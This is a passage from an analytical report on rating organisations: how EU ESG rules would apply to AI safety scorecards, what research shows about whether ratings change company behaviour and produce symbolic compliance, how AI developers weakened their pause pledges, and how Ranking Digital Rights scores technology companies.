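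Regulation may also make rating methods more alike, even without requiring raters to change them. EU raters that cover the environment must publish whether they consider the Paris Agreement on climate change. A rater may add the agreement to its method just to avoid publishing a "no". The effect of this one requirement would be small, and some users would welcome it, but many such requirements could push raters towards the same list of topics. Researchers could check by repeating Berg and colleagues' analysis on ratings from before and after 2026. Greater agreement alone wouldn't prove that the rules caused it, because companies' own reporting is changing too.

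### Would a free AI scorecard need authorisation?

A non-profit that grades AI developers from A to F and publishes the results for free may need EU authorisation, depending on the answers to four questions.

1. **Is the grade an ESG rating?** Probably. A grade for whistleblower protection concerns governance, and one for harm to users concerns social matters. The non-profit might object that the definition doesn't mention catastrophic risk. That would help only if it graded nothing else, and perhaps not even then, since a catastrophe would harm people.
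2. **Is the publisher a rating provider?** Yes, if it is an organisation that issues ratings professionally. An individual such as Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone, is not.
3. **Does it operate in the EU?** A non-profit in Paris does as soon as it publishes its grades. One based only in America doesn't, unless it also supplies EU customers under contract. A permanent office in Brussels might count as an EU establishment.
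4. **Does an exemption apply?** Yes. The regulation excludes ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes.

Even the non-profit in Paris would therefore be exempt. It would lose the exemption if it charged developers to submit data or be graded, or charged readers for any information about the grades. CDP may not qualify for the exemption, because it charges some of the companies that answer its questionnaire. The regulation doesn't settle whether the non-profit could sell advice to developers and remain exempt. A fee for advice isn't a fee for being rated, but it could cast doubt on the non-profit's non-commercial purpose.

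A commercial tracker that grades only AI models would probably also fall outside the regulation, because the regulation covers ratings of organisations, public bodies and financial products, and a model is none of these. If the tracker combined its model grades into a grade for a company such as Google, it could come within scope.

### Duties an AI rater could adopt voluntarily

The regulation asks exempt non-profits to try to follow its transparency rules where these apply. Several of its duties would suit the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI:

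- Send each developer the evidence at least two working days before publication, and correct factual errors without discussing the grade.
- State beside each grade whether the developer took part and whether the rater saw internal documents.
- Keep records for five years that would let someone else reproduce the grade. The institute could archive its reviewers' individual grades this way without publishing them.
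- Disclose funding, ownership and other ties.
- Explain how major new information affects a grade. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches in July 2026, the institute would have had to say whether their grades still stood.
- Have someone who took no part in the grading investigate complaints.

All of these take little work compared with producing the index, and none requires the rater to change its standards. Explaining new information would help readers most, because AI companies can change a lot between editions.

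The rules on staff would be harder to copy. The EU bars analysts from grading a company if, in the past year, they had a job or business tie there that could create a conflict of interest. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to review it, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. A small non-profit that can't find enough reviewers without such ties could let each reviewer grade only companies they have no ties to, and publish their ties to other companies.

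## Whether public ratings change what companies do

A rater can disclose its funding, correct its mistakes and keep good records, and still have no effect on the companies it grades. Reactivity is a change in behaviour that happens because someone is measuring it. The change may not be the one the measurer wanted. For example, a driver might take a longer route to avoid a speed camera instead of slowing down.

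### How a grade can influence a company

A company's managers may respond to a grade out of pride, or because they expect other people to respond to it.

| Who responds | What they might do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Sell shares or charge more for a loan | They use this particular rating and control enough money for the company to notice |
| Customers | Buy from a competitor | They know the grade when they choose, and a better-rated product suits them |
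| Employees | Leave, refuse a job offer, or cite the grade in internal arguments | They have other offers, or bosses who listen |
| Regulators | Investigate, or turn the rater's criteria into rules | They have the legal power and trust the evidence |
| Rivals | Copy the leader or advertise a better grade | They can see what the leader did and can afford it |
| Managers | Improve out of pride or embarrassment | They respect the rater, or care about people who do |

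Pride can lead managers to improve a company's practices even if nobody else reacts to its grade. But managers who think the rating method is unfair can dismiss a bad grade without much embarrassment. Mistral, for example, says the Future of Life Institute's method is unfair to open-weight models.

### Why improvement after a rating proves little

Ranking Digital Rights and the Access to Medicine Index both claim that companies have improved after bad grades, and AI raters have begun to see this too. Sabina Nong of the Future of Life Institute said in Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) that companies were adopting more of the industry's best practices. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken DeepMind by July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely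 lacking* (2025).

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta promised to publish a safety framework, and it did so in February 2025. That alone would have raised its score from SaferAI, even if Meta had not known about the ratings, though it may also have wanted a better score.

Companies may also improve because of new laws, cheaper technology or a scandal elsewhere in the industry. Some get a bad grade after an unusually bad year and then return to normal. Raters also change their criteria, so two editions may not measure the same thing. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, one got a better grade, four got worse ones and three stayed the same. Neither the rise nor the declines prove that the index changed how safe the companies are.

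A better test compares rated companies with similar unrated ones. Suppose rated companies cut their pollution from 100 tonnes to 70, while unrated ones cut theirs from 100 to 80. The rating's estimated effect is then 10 tonnes, not 30. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the ratings, which is more plausible when the choice of which companies to rate is unrelated to pollution.

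### What happened when KLD rated more companies

KLD began rating the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003. Because it chose which companies to add by size, it accidentally created a way to test whether ratings change what companies do. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred companies. Newly rated companies with poor environmental ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or those with better ratings did.

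This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary rating can change companies' physical conduct and not just their policies. American law requires factories to report toxic emissions, and the government can fine them for false reports. One objection is that heavy polluters have more waste to cut, whether or not they are rated. The study partly addressed this by controlling for whether a company already polluted more per dollar of revenue than was typical in its industry.

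Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, used the same expansion to test whether companies respond when KLD rates their competitors. A manager may copy a highly rated competitor, for example, or expect KLD to rate her own company next. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each one's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings. They compared each company's emissions with its earlier emissions, adjusting for its size and the general downward trend.

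On average, a company's emissions were 6.6% lower when the share of its competitors with a rating rose by one percentage point. The relationship depended on the company's own rating.

| Company's own rating | Difference in emissions per extra point of rated competitors |
|---|---|
| Poor | 14.8% lower |
| Good, mixed or neutral | 9.2% lower |
| None | No clear difference |

Poorly rated companies responded to rated competitors only in industries with heavy regulation or strong competition. Unrated companies responded only in heavily regulated industries, where their emissions were about 7% lower per point. This suggests ratings work better alongside regulation than in place of it, though Sharkey and Bromley call their comparisons between industries preliminary.

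The direction of these results is more credible than their size. For poorly rated companies in competitive industries, the coefficients imply that a ten-point rise in the percentage of competitors that are rated would accompany a 98% drop in emissions, which is hard to believe. Only about 70 of the 854 yearly records came from poorly rated companies, so splitting them by industry leaves very little data. Sharkey and Bromley also measured emissions as the logarithm of pounds plus one, which exaggerates small changes. On that scale, a cut from 1,000 pounds to zero counts ten times as much as a cut from a million pounds to 500,000, although the second cut is 500 times larger.

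### What happens when MSCI changes a rating

Investors are the main audience for ESG ratings, so their response should be the easiest to find. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) looked for this response using 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020. The study tracked each company before and after a rating change and compared it with companies whose ratings had not changed.

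Funds with an explicit ESG aim did respond, but slowly. They owned 13.1% less of a company two years after a downgrade than just before it, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. MSCI's ratings explained what these funds held, and ratings from Sustainalytics, Moody's, ISS and S&P explained nothing more once MSCI's were taken into account. An accurate rating may therefore have no effect because investors use a different one.

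In the year after a downgrade, a company's shares also returned 2.37 percentage points less than expected, while upgrades had a weaker positive effect. The ESG funds are very unlikely to have caused this alone, because they owned only 0.03% of the median company, which would be $3 million of a company worth $10 billion. Selling 13.1% of that stake would mean selling about $400,000 of shares, whereas a 2.37% fall would reduce the company's value by $237 million. Other investors may also follow MSCI's ratings, or some downgrades may reflect problems that would have hurt the share price anyway.

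The effect on conduct was much smaller. After an upgrade or downgrade, companies didn't significantly change their capital spending or their management of environmental and social issues. They did improve their governance after a downgrade and let it weaken after an upgrade. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel speculate that this is because governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial. But the same pattern would appear if some governance scores had moved temporarily and then returned to their earlier levels. The study also uses MSCI's own scores to measure governance, so the improvement may partly be a change in how companies looked to MSCI.

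Bad publicity may change company behavior more than a rating downgrade does. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) studied companies in many countries and found that the companies improved their environmental and social practices after negative news about those practices. A negative news story is about a specific fault, whereas an MSCI downgrade may mean only that competitors have improved.

A good rating can lead a company to do less. In the early 1990s, KLD began to call companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity, hoping to shame the others into giving more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the others didn't respond, while the "generous" companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. They suspect that managers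 feared looking wasteful to shareholders, and they found that analysts and large investors eventually penalised companies with favourable ratings. Since giving fell to almost exactly KLD's threshold, some managers may also have learned that giving more than 1.5% didn't improve their rating.

### Compulsory grades for restaurants and surgeons

Governments can make ratings much harder to ignore. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already visited restaurants, but few diners knew the results. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Inspectors could have become more generous once grades affected revenue, so hospital admissions are better evidence that hygiene improved. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades reduced admissions for food-borne illness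 by 20%.

That estimate has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) expanded the hospital data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading. Admissions fell sharply as the outbreak ended, and they fell in much the same way in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Their objection concerns the health result, so diners may still have responded to the grades. But it shows that even a study with a comparison group can mistake the effect of something else for the effect of a rating if the groups differ in a way nobody noticed.

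Public ratings can change behavior in harmful ways, as report cards on heart surgeons show. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass operations. A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The states adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the adjustments leave out. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led doctors and hospitals to avoid difficult cases. On balance, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study covered only the first few years, so the longer-term effect may have been better.

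An AI developer could respond similarly to a grade based on disclosed incidents. It could reduce the number of incidents by running fewer dangerous tests, but it would then know less about its models.

### How rankings changed law schools

Ratings can also change an organisation's priorities. Espeland and Sauder (2007) interviewed people at American law schools about the rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The schools at first condemned the rankings, but applicants and employers used them, so deans had to care about them. Because entrance test scores counted towards a school's rank, schools had a reason to spend scholarship money on applicants with high scores instead of those who needed help with fees.

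The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling. Part of a school's rank came from a reputation survey, and many of the lawyers and academics surveyed knew little about most schools. If they relied on last year's ranking, a school's previous rank raised or lowered its new one. Schools could come to resemble their ranks even if the original order was arbitrary.

A dean who privately thinks school rankings are foolish may still consider them when deciding whom to admit. An AI company's board could similarly give its safety team a target grade on the AI Safety Index. The team would then have a reason to prioritize whatever earns points, including policies that exist mainly on paper, over dangers the index leaves out.

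### When companies respond

The companies in these studies responded most clearly when they could control what the rater measured, when someone with power over them cared, and when improving was cheap. Toxic emissions often met all three conditions. Sharkey and Bromley list examples from government records. An electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. A company can make such changes within a year, and some save money.

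MSCI's downgrades may do little partly because companies don't fully control their grades. A company can improve and still be downgraded if its competitors improve faster or MSCI changes its view of which issues matter. Cost alone doesn't explain the results. Giving more to charity is simple, but companies that KLD hadn't called generous saw no reason to do it, probably because few shareholders wanted them to.

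If AI developers respond in the same way, a scorecard should have its largest effect on cheap measures within a company's control, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. It should have much less effect on whether a company delays a profitable model for more testing, because a delay is expensive and might lose customers to a competitor. Because the Future of Life Institute averages its grades, cheap improvements alone can raise a company's overall score. A rater who wants the expensive improvements would need a powerful audience that wants them too, such as a regulator or a large customer that won't buy without them.

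### AI developers' responses to outside evaluations

The closest evidence on AI is about findings on particular models rather than company grades. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an intended cycle in which evaluators find a problem, the developer fixes it, and someone retests the model before release. It also says that evaluators are in a weak position because no uniform rules govern their work with the companies.

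*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues (Belfer Center, November 2026), looked for public evidence that developers complete the cycle. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the review's criteria for significant risk.

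The researchers found no specific and proportionate response in public documents for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

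The 86% figure may include dangerous findings that companies acted on. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed announcement could help attackers, or it may announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If developers quietly fixed half of the 154 findings behind that figure, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, instead of 14%. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations, but a review of public documents would miss any resulting change that OpenAI didn't disclose.

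The other 25 findings do not prove influence either. A developer that credits an outside evaluator may already have found the problem itself, and the review has no comparison group of flaws that nobody outside the company reported. Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to what is public and attributable. This narrower conclusion still matters, because a promise to work with outside evaluators is of little use to the public if nobody can check what happened to the findings. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs and transport.

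Even a perfect record of companies' responses wouldn't settle whether scorecards work. An evaluator can tell a developer privately that a particular safeguard fails, and engineers can fix it. Engineers can't tell what to fix from an overall grade of C+, although they might from the detailed results behind it. But a public grade may reach recruits, investors and legislators who would never read a technical report.

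### What nobody has shown about AI scorecards

No published study has shown that an AI safety scorecard caused a developer to adopt a safety measure, delay a release or spend more on safety. Nor has any shown that a grade changed which companies investors funded, customers bought from or researchers joined. Max Tegmark says the AI Safety Index affects internal discussions, which may be true, but those discussions don't necessarily change what companies do. Scorecards may still have effects that studies haven't shown, because the oldest is only about three years old and effects would be hard to detect among so few companies.

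The method used to study KLD doesn't transfer well to AI safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute graded Mistral for the first time in Summer 2026, so a researcher could compare its later progress with that of Cohere, which the institute hasn't graded. But SaferAI had already graded Cohere's framework, and a new chief executive or a new law, rather than the grade, could easily explain any difference between the two companies.

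A better test would compare different practices within the same companies. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* tests whether companies change their behaviour when Sustainalytics changes its method, and an AI rater could run a stronger version of that test. Suppose the institute chose 20 safety practices that it had never graded, picked ten at random and announced that they would count in the next edition. It would record all 20 at all nine companies before and after the announcement, and keep the other ten secret until it had finished. If the companies improved more on the announced practices, a new law or a general change of attitude would be an unlikely explanation, because either should affect both sets about equally. The institute would need to choose practices that outsiders can observe without asking the companies, since a survey question about a secret practice would reveal it.

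## Symbolic compliance with ratings

A company that wants a better grade can change its conduct or only its paperwork, and a rater who relies on public documents may not be able to tell which it did. Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between a company's policies and its practices, or between its practices and the results it wants.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many rules and departments because outsiders expect them, even though these hardly affect the organisations' work. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents. But meeting every such expectation would get in the way of the work, so organisations keep their formal policies separate from their daily work and avoid inspecting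 themselves closely, which is known as policy–practice decoupling.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that another kind of decoupling, means–ends decoupling, is now more common and does more damage. The company follows its policy, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. This can go on for years when it is hard to tell whether an activity achieves its intended result. The company adds staff to monitor the activity, keeps reforming itself and often diverts money from its main goals.

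Both kinds differ from selective disclosure and fraud. Suppose an AI developer promises to test every model before release to see whether it can help someone make biological weapons.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | The company publishes the promise, but staff release a model without running the test |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff always run the test, but its textbook questions reveal little about whether the model would help a real attacker |
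| Selective disclosure | Staff run ten good tests, and the company publishes only the seven with reassuring results |
| Fraud | The company knowingly reports a test that nobody ran, and customers buy the model because of it |

A gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, can become fraud if managers keep advertising a policy they know their staff ignore, but the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons. When parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

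### How companies respond to ESG ratings

Clementino and Perkins (2020), in *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, interviewed companies operating in Italy and sorted their responses into four types, based on whether they conformed or resisted and how actively. According to The Fifth Estate's *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*, companies most often responded by publishing more information on the rated topics, in a format that suited the raters. Fewer changed their policies or practices, and those that introduced new policies were already working to meet raters' criteria. Their responses depended largely on whether managers expected a better score to benefit the business.

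Most of the companies were utilities, so the results may not hold elsewhere. But managers have little reason to claim falsely that their company changed its reporting and not much else. Slager and Gond interviewed 75 managers from 60 companies and also found four types of response, the most common of which was complaining.

Publishing more is an improvement if the new information is representative. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied when companies' disclosures are unrepresentative, using data on 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For example, a company might report eight of its ten kinds of pollution when the other two cause 70% of the damage, so its report covers only 30% of the damage.

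Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger exposure to international norms. The researchers suggest that campaigners watch heavy polluters closely, and that being caught would hurt such a company more than hiding its worst figures would help it. Countries with many campaign groups differ from others in many ways, so scrutiny may not be the whole explanation. If it is a large part, AI raters should worry more about selective disclosure by developers that few people watch.

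### Better scores without cleaner factories

Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia used monthly Sustainalytics data from 2009 to 2019 to test whether better scores reflect physical change. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion one percentage point more weight, companies' scores on that criterion rose by about 14% of a typical change. The rise came in the same month, which is very little time to change how a factory works.

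The researchers isolated the part of each score that moved with the weights and found that it did not predict fewer damaging news stories over the following year. They also found little evidence that it predicted how much toxic waste companies released, recycled or treated over the next two years. Scores moved with the weights most strongly for criteria on preparedness, many of which a company can meet by drafting a policy on, for example, data privacy or conflict minerals.

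Sustainalytics may have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed that criterion's weight. That would explain why scores became more volatile, but not why they tended to rise. The researchers think companies influenced their own scores, because Sustainalytics sent each company a draft report and invited comments. Their study is a working paper, and failing to find a physical effect doesn't prove there was none.

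The result differs from Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies cut toxic emissions after KLD rated them poorly. The two raters may have rewarded different things. KLD based many of its criticisms on events such as fines, which a company can't undo by writing a policy.

### When a paper promise becomes binding

A promise that a company makes only for show can still change its practice later, because critics, staff and courts can hold the company to it. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Facebook with deceiving users by telling them they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. The settlement imposed a 20-year order requiring a privacy programme and regular outside assessments. Even this binding promise did not guarantee good conduct, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

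Staff can also turn a symbolic policy into a real one. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a post-communist government agency that adopted a formal budgeting method for show, while officials kept dividing the money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the method. As these recruits gained influence, the agency began to use the method in earnest.

AI developers can escape their safety frameworks more easily, because they can usually rewrite them. Laws are beginning to change this. Illinois, for example, will require audits that check a developer against its own framework. But a company that expects enforcement also has a reason to promise less. According to the Future of Life Institute, five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits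 or a clear decision-maker. One would expect this from companies that want to comply without binding themselves tightly, but the laws may not have caused it.

Vague wording also makes it harder for staff to enforce the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage because they are the only two of the nine graded companies with published whistleblowing policies, but their employees can report a breach of the framework only if it makes commitments specific enough to be breached.

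### Weakened pledges to pause

In a pledge to pause, a company promises to stop developing or releasing a model if it approaches a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, even though their frameworks had become fuller in other respects.

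Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

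The companies mainly cite competition as their reason. In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

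This argument has some force. If a rival would build an equally dangerous model a month later with worse safeguards, a pause by the leader delays the danger by a month and may then put the rival in front. The argument is weaker if the leader's own progress pushes its rivals to hurry, or if a pause would persuade governments to act. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if each one waits for the others to stop, none of them will.

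Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that developers should be able to slow down or stop work on the most capable models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such call depends on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms outsiders can verify. Competition is a good reason to ask for verification, but it doesn't explain why the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

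A company that openly rewrites a pledge isn't committing fraud. The change may even reduce policy–practice decoupling, since a company that would never have paused alone now has a policy closer to what it would do. But the new policy does less to prevent a disaster, which was the pledge's purpose. A rater who counts definitions and procedures could record the new version as an improvement. To avoid this, raters should compare each framework with the previous version and list the promises the company has removed.

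### Which criteria need evidence from inside

Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the eight White House commitments. They gave a company credit only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had kept its promise. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken the promise, or that it had kept it but published nothing about it.

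Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The commitment has three indicators, so all the companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

Those scores don't prove that security was poor. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, a detailed account of their security could help a thief, and some of the companies largely don't develop models. High scores also need caution. Some indicators, such as whether a company advances AI safety research, are so broad that a company could satisfy them with work it would have done anyway. The six highest scorers were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have taken the commitments more seriously or just published more. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment six months after signing,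 partly so that outsiders can judge whether signing changed anything.

For some common criteria, the next table lists the least a company could do to meet each one and the evidence that would show whether its practice had changed.

| Criterion | Cheapest way to meet it | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a code or pledge | A signature | Decisions the company made differently as a result |
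| Whistleblowing policy | A published document | Records of complaints, investigations and what happened to those who complained |
| Danger thresholds | Wording vague enough to fit any result | Test results, and records of who approved the release |
| Model weight security | A statement that few staff have access | Access logs, and an outside team's attempt to break in |
| Outside testing | A brief test just before release | The full report, and the date when staff began using the model |

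Signatures take the least effort to provide. In the Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain, companies with no framework could still earn a little credit for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams, which may explain why they got a D− while DeepSeek got an F. In the information sharing domain, two indicators reward a signature or an endorsement, but with equal weights they would make up only about 3% of a company's overall score.

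Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, like Meta, had records on whistleblowing that fell short of their policies. Some of the evidence consists of allegations, which the companies' own files might confirm or refute.

Outside testing can be done well and still come too late. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after some period of broad use inside the company. It deserves credit for disclosing this, since no other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. But a test that finishes so late can't prevent an accident during that period. This is means–ends decoupling if the test is meant to protect against internal accidents, though it may still protect the public after release.

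Some criteria require more than drafting a document. A human uplift trial, for example, compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, to measure how much the model increases their ability to cause harm. The institute's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model under review.

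## Scorecards of technology companies on rights, privacy and energy

Campaigners and researchers have graded technology companies since 2006, on issues from toxic plastics to government surveillance. Their scorecards differ greatly in size. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) collects tens of thousands of data points for each edition, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) first scorecard simply awarded each company up to four stars. Anyone designing an AI scorecard has to decide how much data to collect.

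### How Ranking Digital Rights scores a company

Rebecca MacKinnon, an author and internet freedom activist, founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) in 2013. According to the group's website (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025), she wanted to find out which companies, if any, led the industry on digital rights, and to give the others concrete steps to follow. Maréchal (2015) called the project a new kind of human rights advocacy because it judges companies instead of governments and doesn't rely on lawsuits or directly on new laws.

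Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) groups its standards under three headings. Governance covers whether directors and managers oversee human rights and assess the company's effects on them. Freedom of expression covers the rules for removing posts, closing accounts and answering government demands. Privacy covers what data the company collects about its users, who it shares that data with and how it protects it. The 2020 method divides each heading into indicators and each indicator into questions called elements (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020).

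According to the *2020 Research Process* of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), an element earns 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 if researchers find nothing. It also earns 0 if the company's own documents make clear that it doesn't give users the information. RDR leaves out elements that don't apply.

One researcher collects a company's policies and a second checks the findings. Staff resolve any differences, then send the company its preliminary results and decide whether its comments justify a change. Next, they compare all the companies on each indicator before setting the final scores. That comparison should limit the halo effect found among ESG raters, because staff look at one topic across many companies instead of one company across many topics.

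### A worked example: network shutdowns

Governments sometimes order telephone companies to cut off mobile or internet service, often to stifle protest. Access Now, a digital-rights group, and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). One of Ranking Digital Rights' indicators covers what companies tell the public about such orders.

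The table below applies RDR's points to four of the matters it reported on in 2026. Statistics get half marks because RDR called them incomplete. The scores are not RDR's own, because the full indicator also covers other matters, such as how a company handles an order.

| Company | Says it may have to obey shutdown orders | Commits to challenging improper orders | Publishes figures on compliance | Commits to telling affected users | Average |
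|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Telenor | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 62.5 |
| MTN | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Vodafone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each of the other eight | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

MTN and Telefónica tie on this measure, although Telefónica promises to resist improper shutdown orders and MTN promises to tell customers why their service has been cut off. Neither promise shows how the company responded to actual orders. A company that shut down its network ten times and reported every case could outscore one that had no shutdowns and published nothing.

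RDR also grades a telephone company mainly on its group policies and on its operations in its home country. It therefore bases MTN's local score on South Africa and Vodafone's on Britain, though their customers in other countries may face more pressure from the state. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network used RDR's method in Albania and found that Vodafone's subsidiary there, unlike its parent, made no public commitment to resist excessive government demands.

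### Why RDR doesn't adjust for national law

A law can prevent a company from answering some of RDR's questions, for example by making the number of surveillance orders secret. RDR still gives the company zero for the missing answer, because it grades what companies do "regardless of the reason". It describes the legal background in each company's report and encourages companies to lobby for better laws.

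One obvious objection is that the score then partly measures a government. Suppose an indicator has five elements and the law forbids a company to disclose anything on two of them. The company can score at most 60. A company in a freer country that could disclose all five but chooses to disclose only three also gets 60. The two scores are equally accurate about what users know, but only the second company deserves blame for the missing disclosures. There may also be a cultural bias. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) argues that a Western-leaning perspective has tended to dominate definitions of internet freedom.

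If RDR instead adjusted the score by marking the two forbidden elements as not applicable, the first company could get 100 while its users still didn't know about surveillance. MacKinnon told DW Akademie (2018) that a company's employees would go to jail if it broke the law, but that the company can still be open with its users and consider whether to operate in the country.

The 2025 results suggest that Chinese companies had more room to improve than the objection implies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress in that edition, mostly in governance, while staying silent about government demands. RDR credits part of the change to a regulatory crackdown in China, so national law can also raise a score. It would be fairest to publish the unadjusted score and mark the elements that the law forbids. Readers could then see what users know and how much of the gap the company could have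 closed. The AI Safety Index instead lets its reviewers decide how much Chinese law should count, which is more flexible but hides the adjustment from readers.

### Results from 2015 to 2026

| Edition | Companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, first index | 8 internet and 8 telephone companies | Google, 65% |
| 2025, Big Tech | 14 | Microsoft, 50% |
| 2026, telephone companies | 12 | Telefónica, 57% |

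In the 2015 index, only six of the 16 companies scored at least 50%, and nearly half scored below 25%. *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable* (MacKinnon, 2015) described the index as a diagnostic test rather than a certificate. Google came first but scored poorly on disclosing how it shared user information with third parties. South Korea's Kakao came fifth but led on eight of the 31 indicators.

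In 2020, RDR added indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising, which lowered most companies' scores, so the fall in the top score from 65% to 50% doesn't mean that companies have become less open. RDR also re-examines old disclosures in each edition. Telefónica disclosed slightly less in 2026 than in 2022, but its headline score didn't change because corrections to the earlier assessment offset the decline. RDR explains this in a footnote that many readers will miss.

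Microsoft's first place in 2025 shows that a company can rise in rank without improving its score. Microsoft scored 50%, as it had in 2022, and moved up because X, formerly Twitter, fell to seventh. X had become a private company under Elon Musk and eliminated its human rights team. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) calls X's decline the largest in the index's history. Twitter's years in first place evidently gave Musk little reason to keep the policies that had earned it that rank.

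Most other Big Tech companies improved. In 2026, so did nine of the 12 telephone companies, whose average rose from 29 to 34. MTN climbed from sixth to second and América Móvil from seventh to third. But only six points separated MTN in second place (42%) from Orange in eighth (36%) in Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* (2026). Vodafone and AT&T lost about two points each and dropped from the top three to fifth and sixth.

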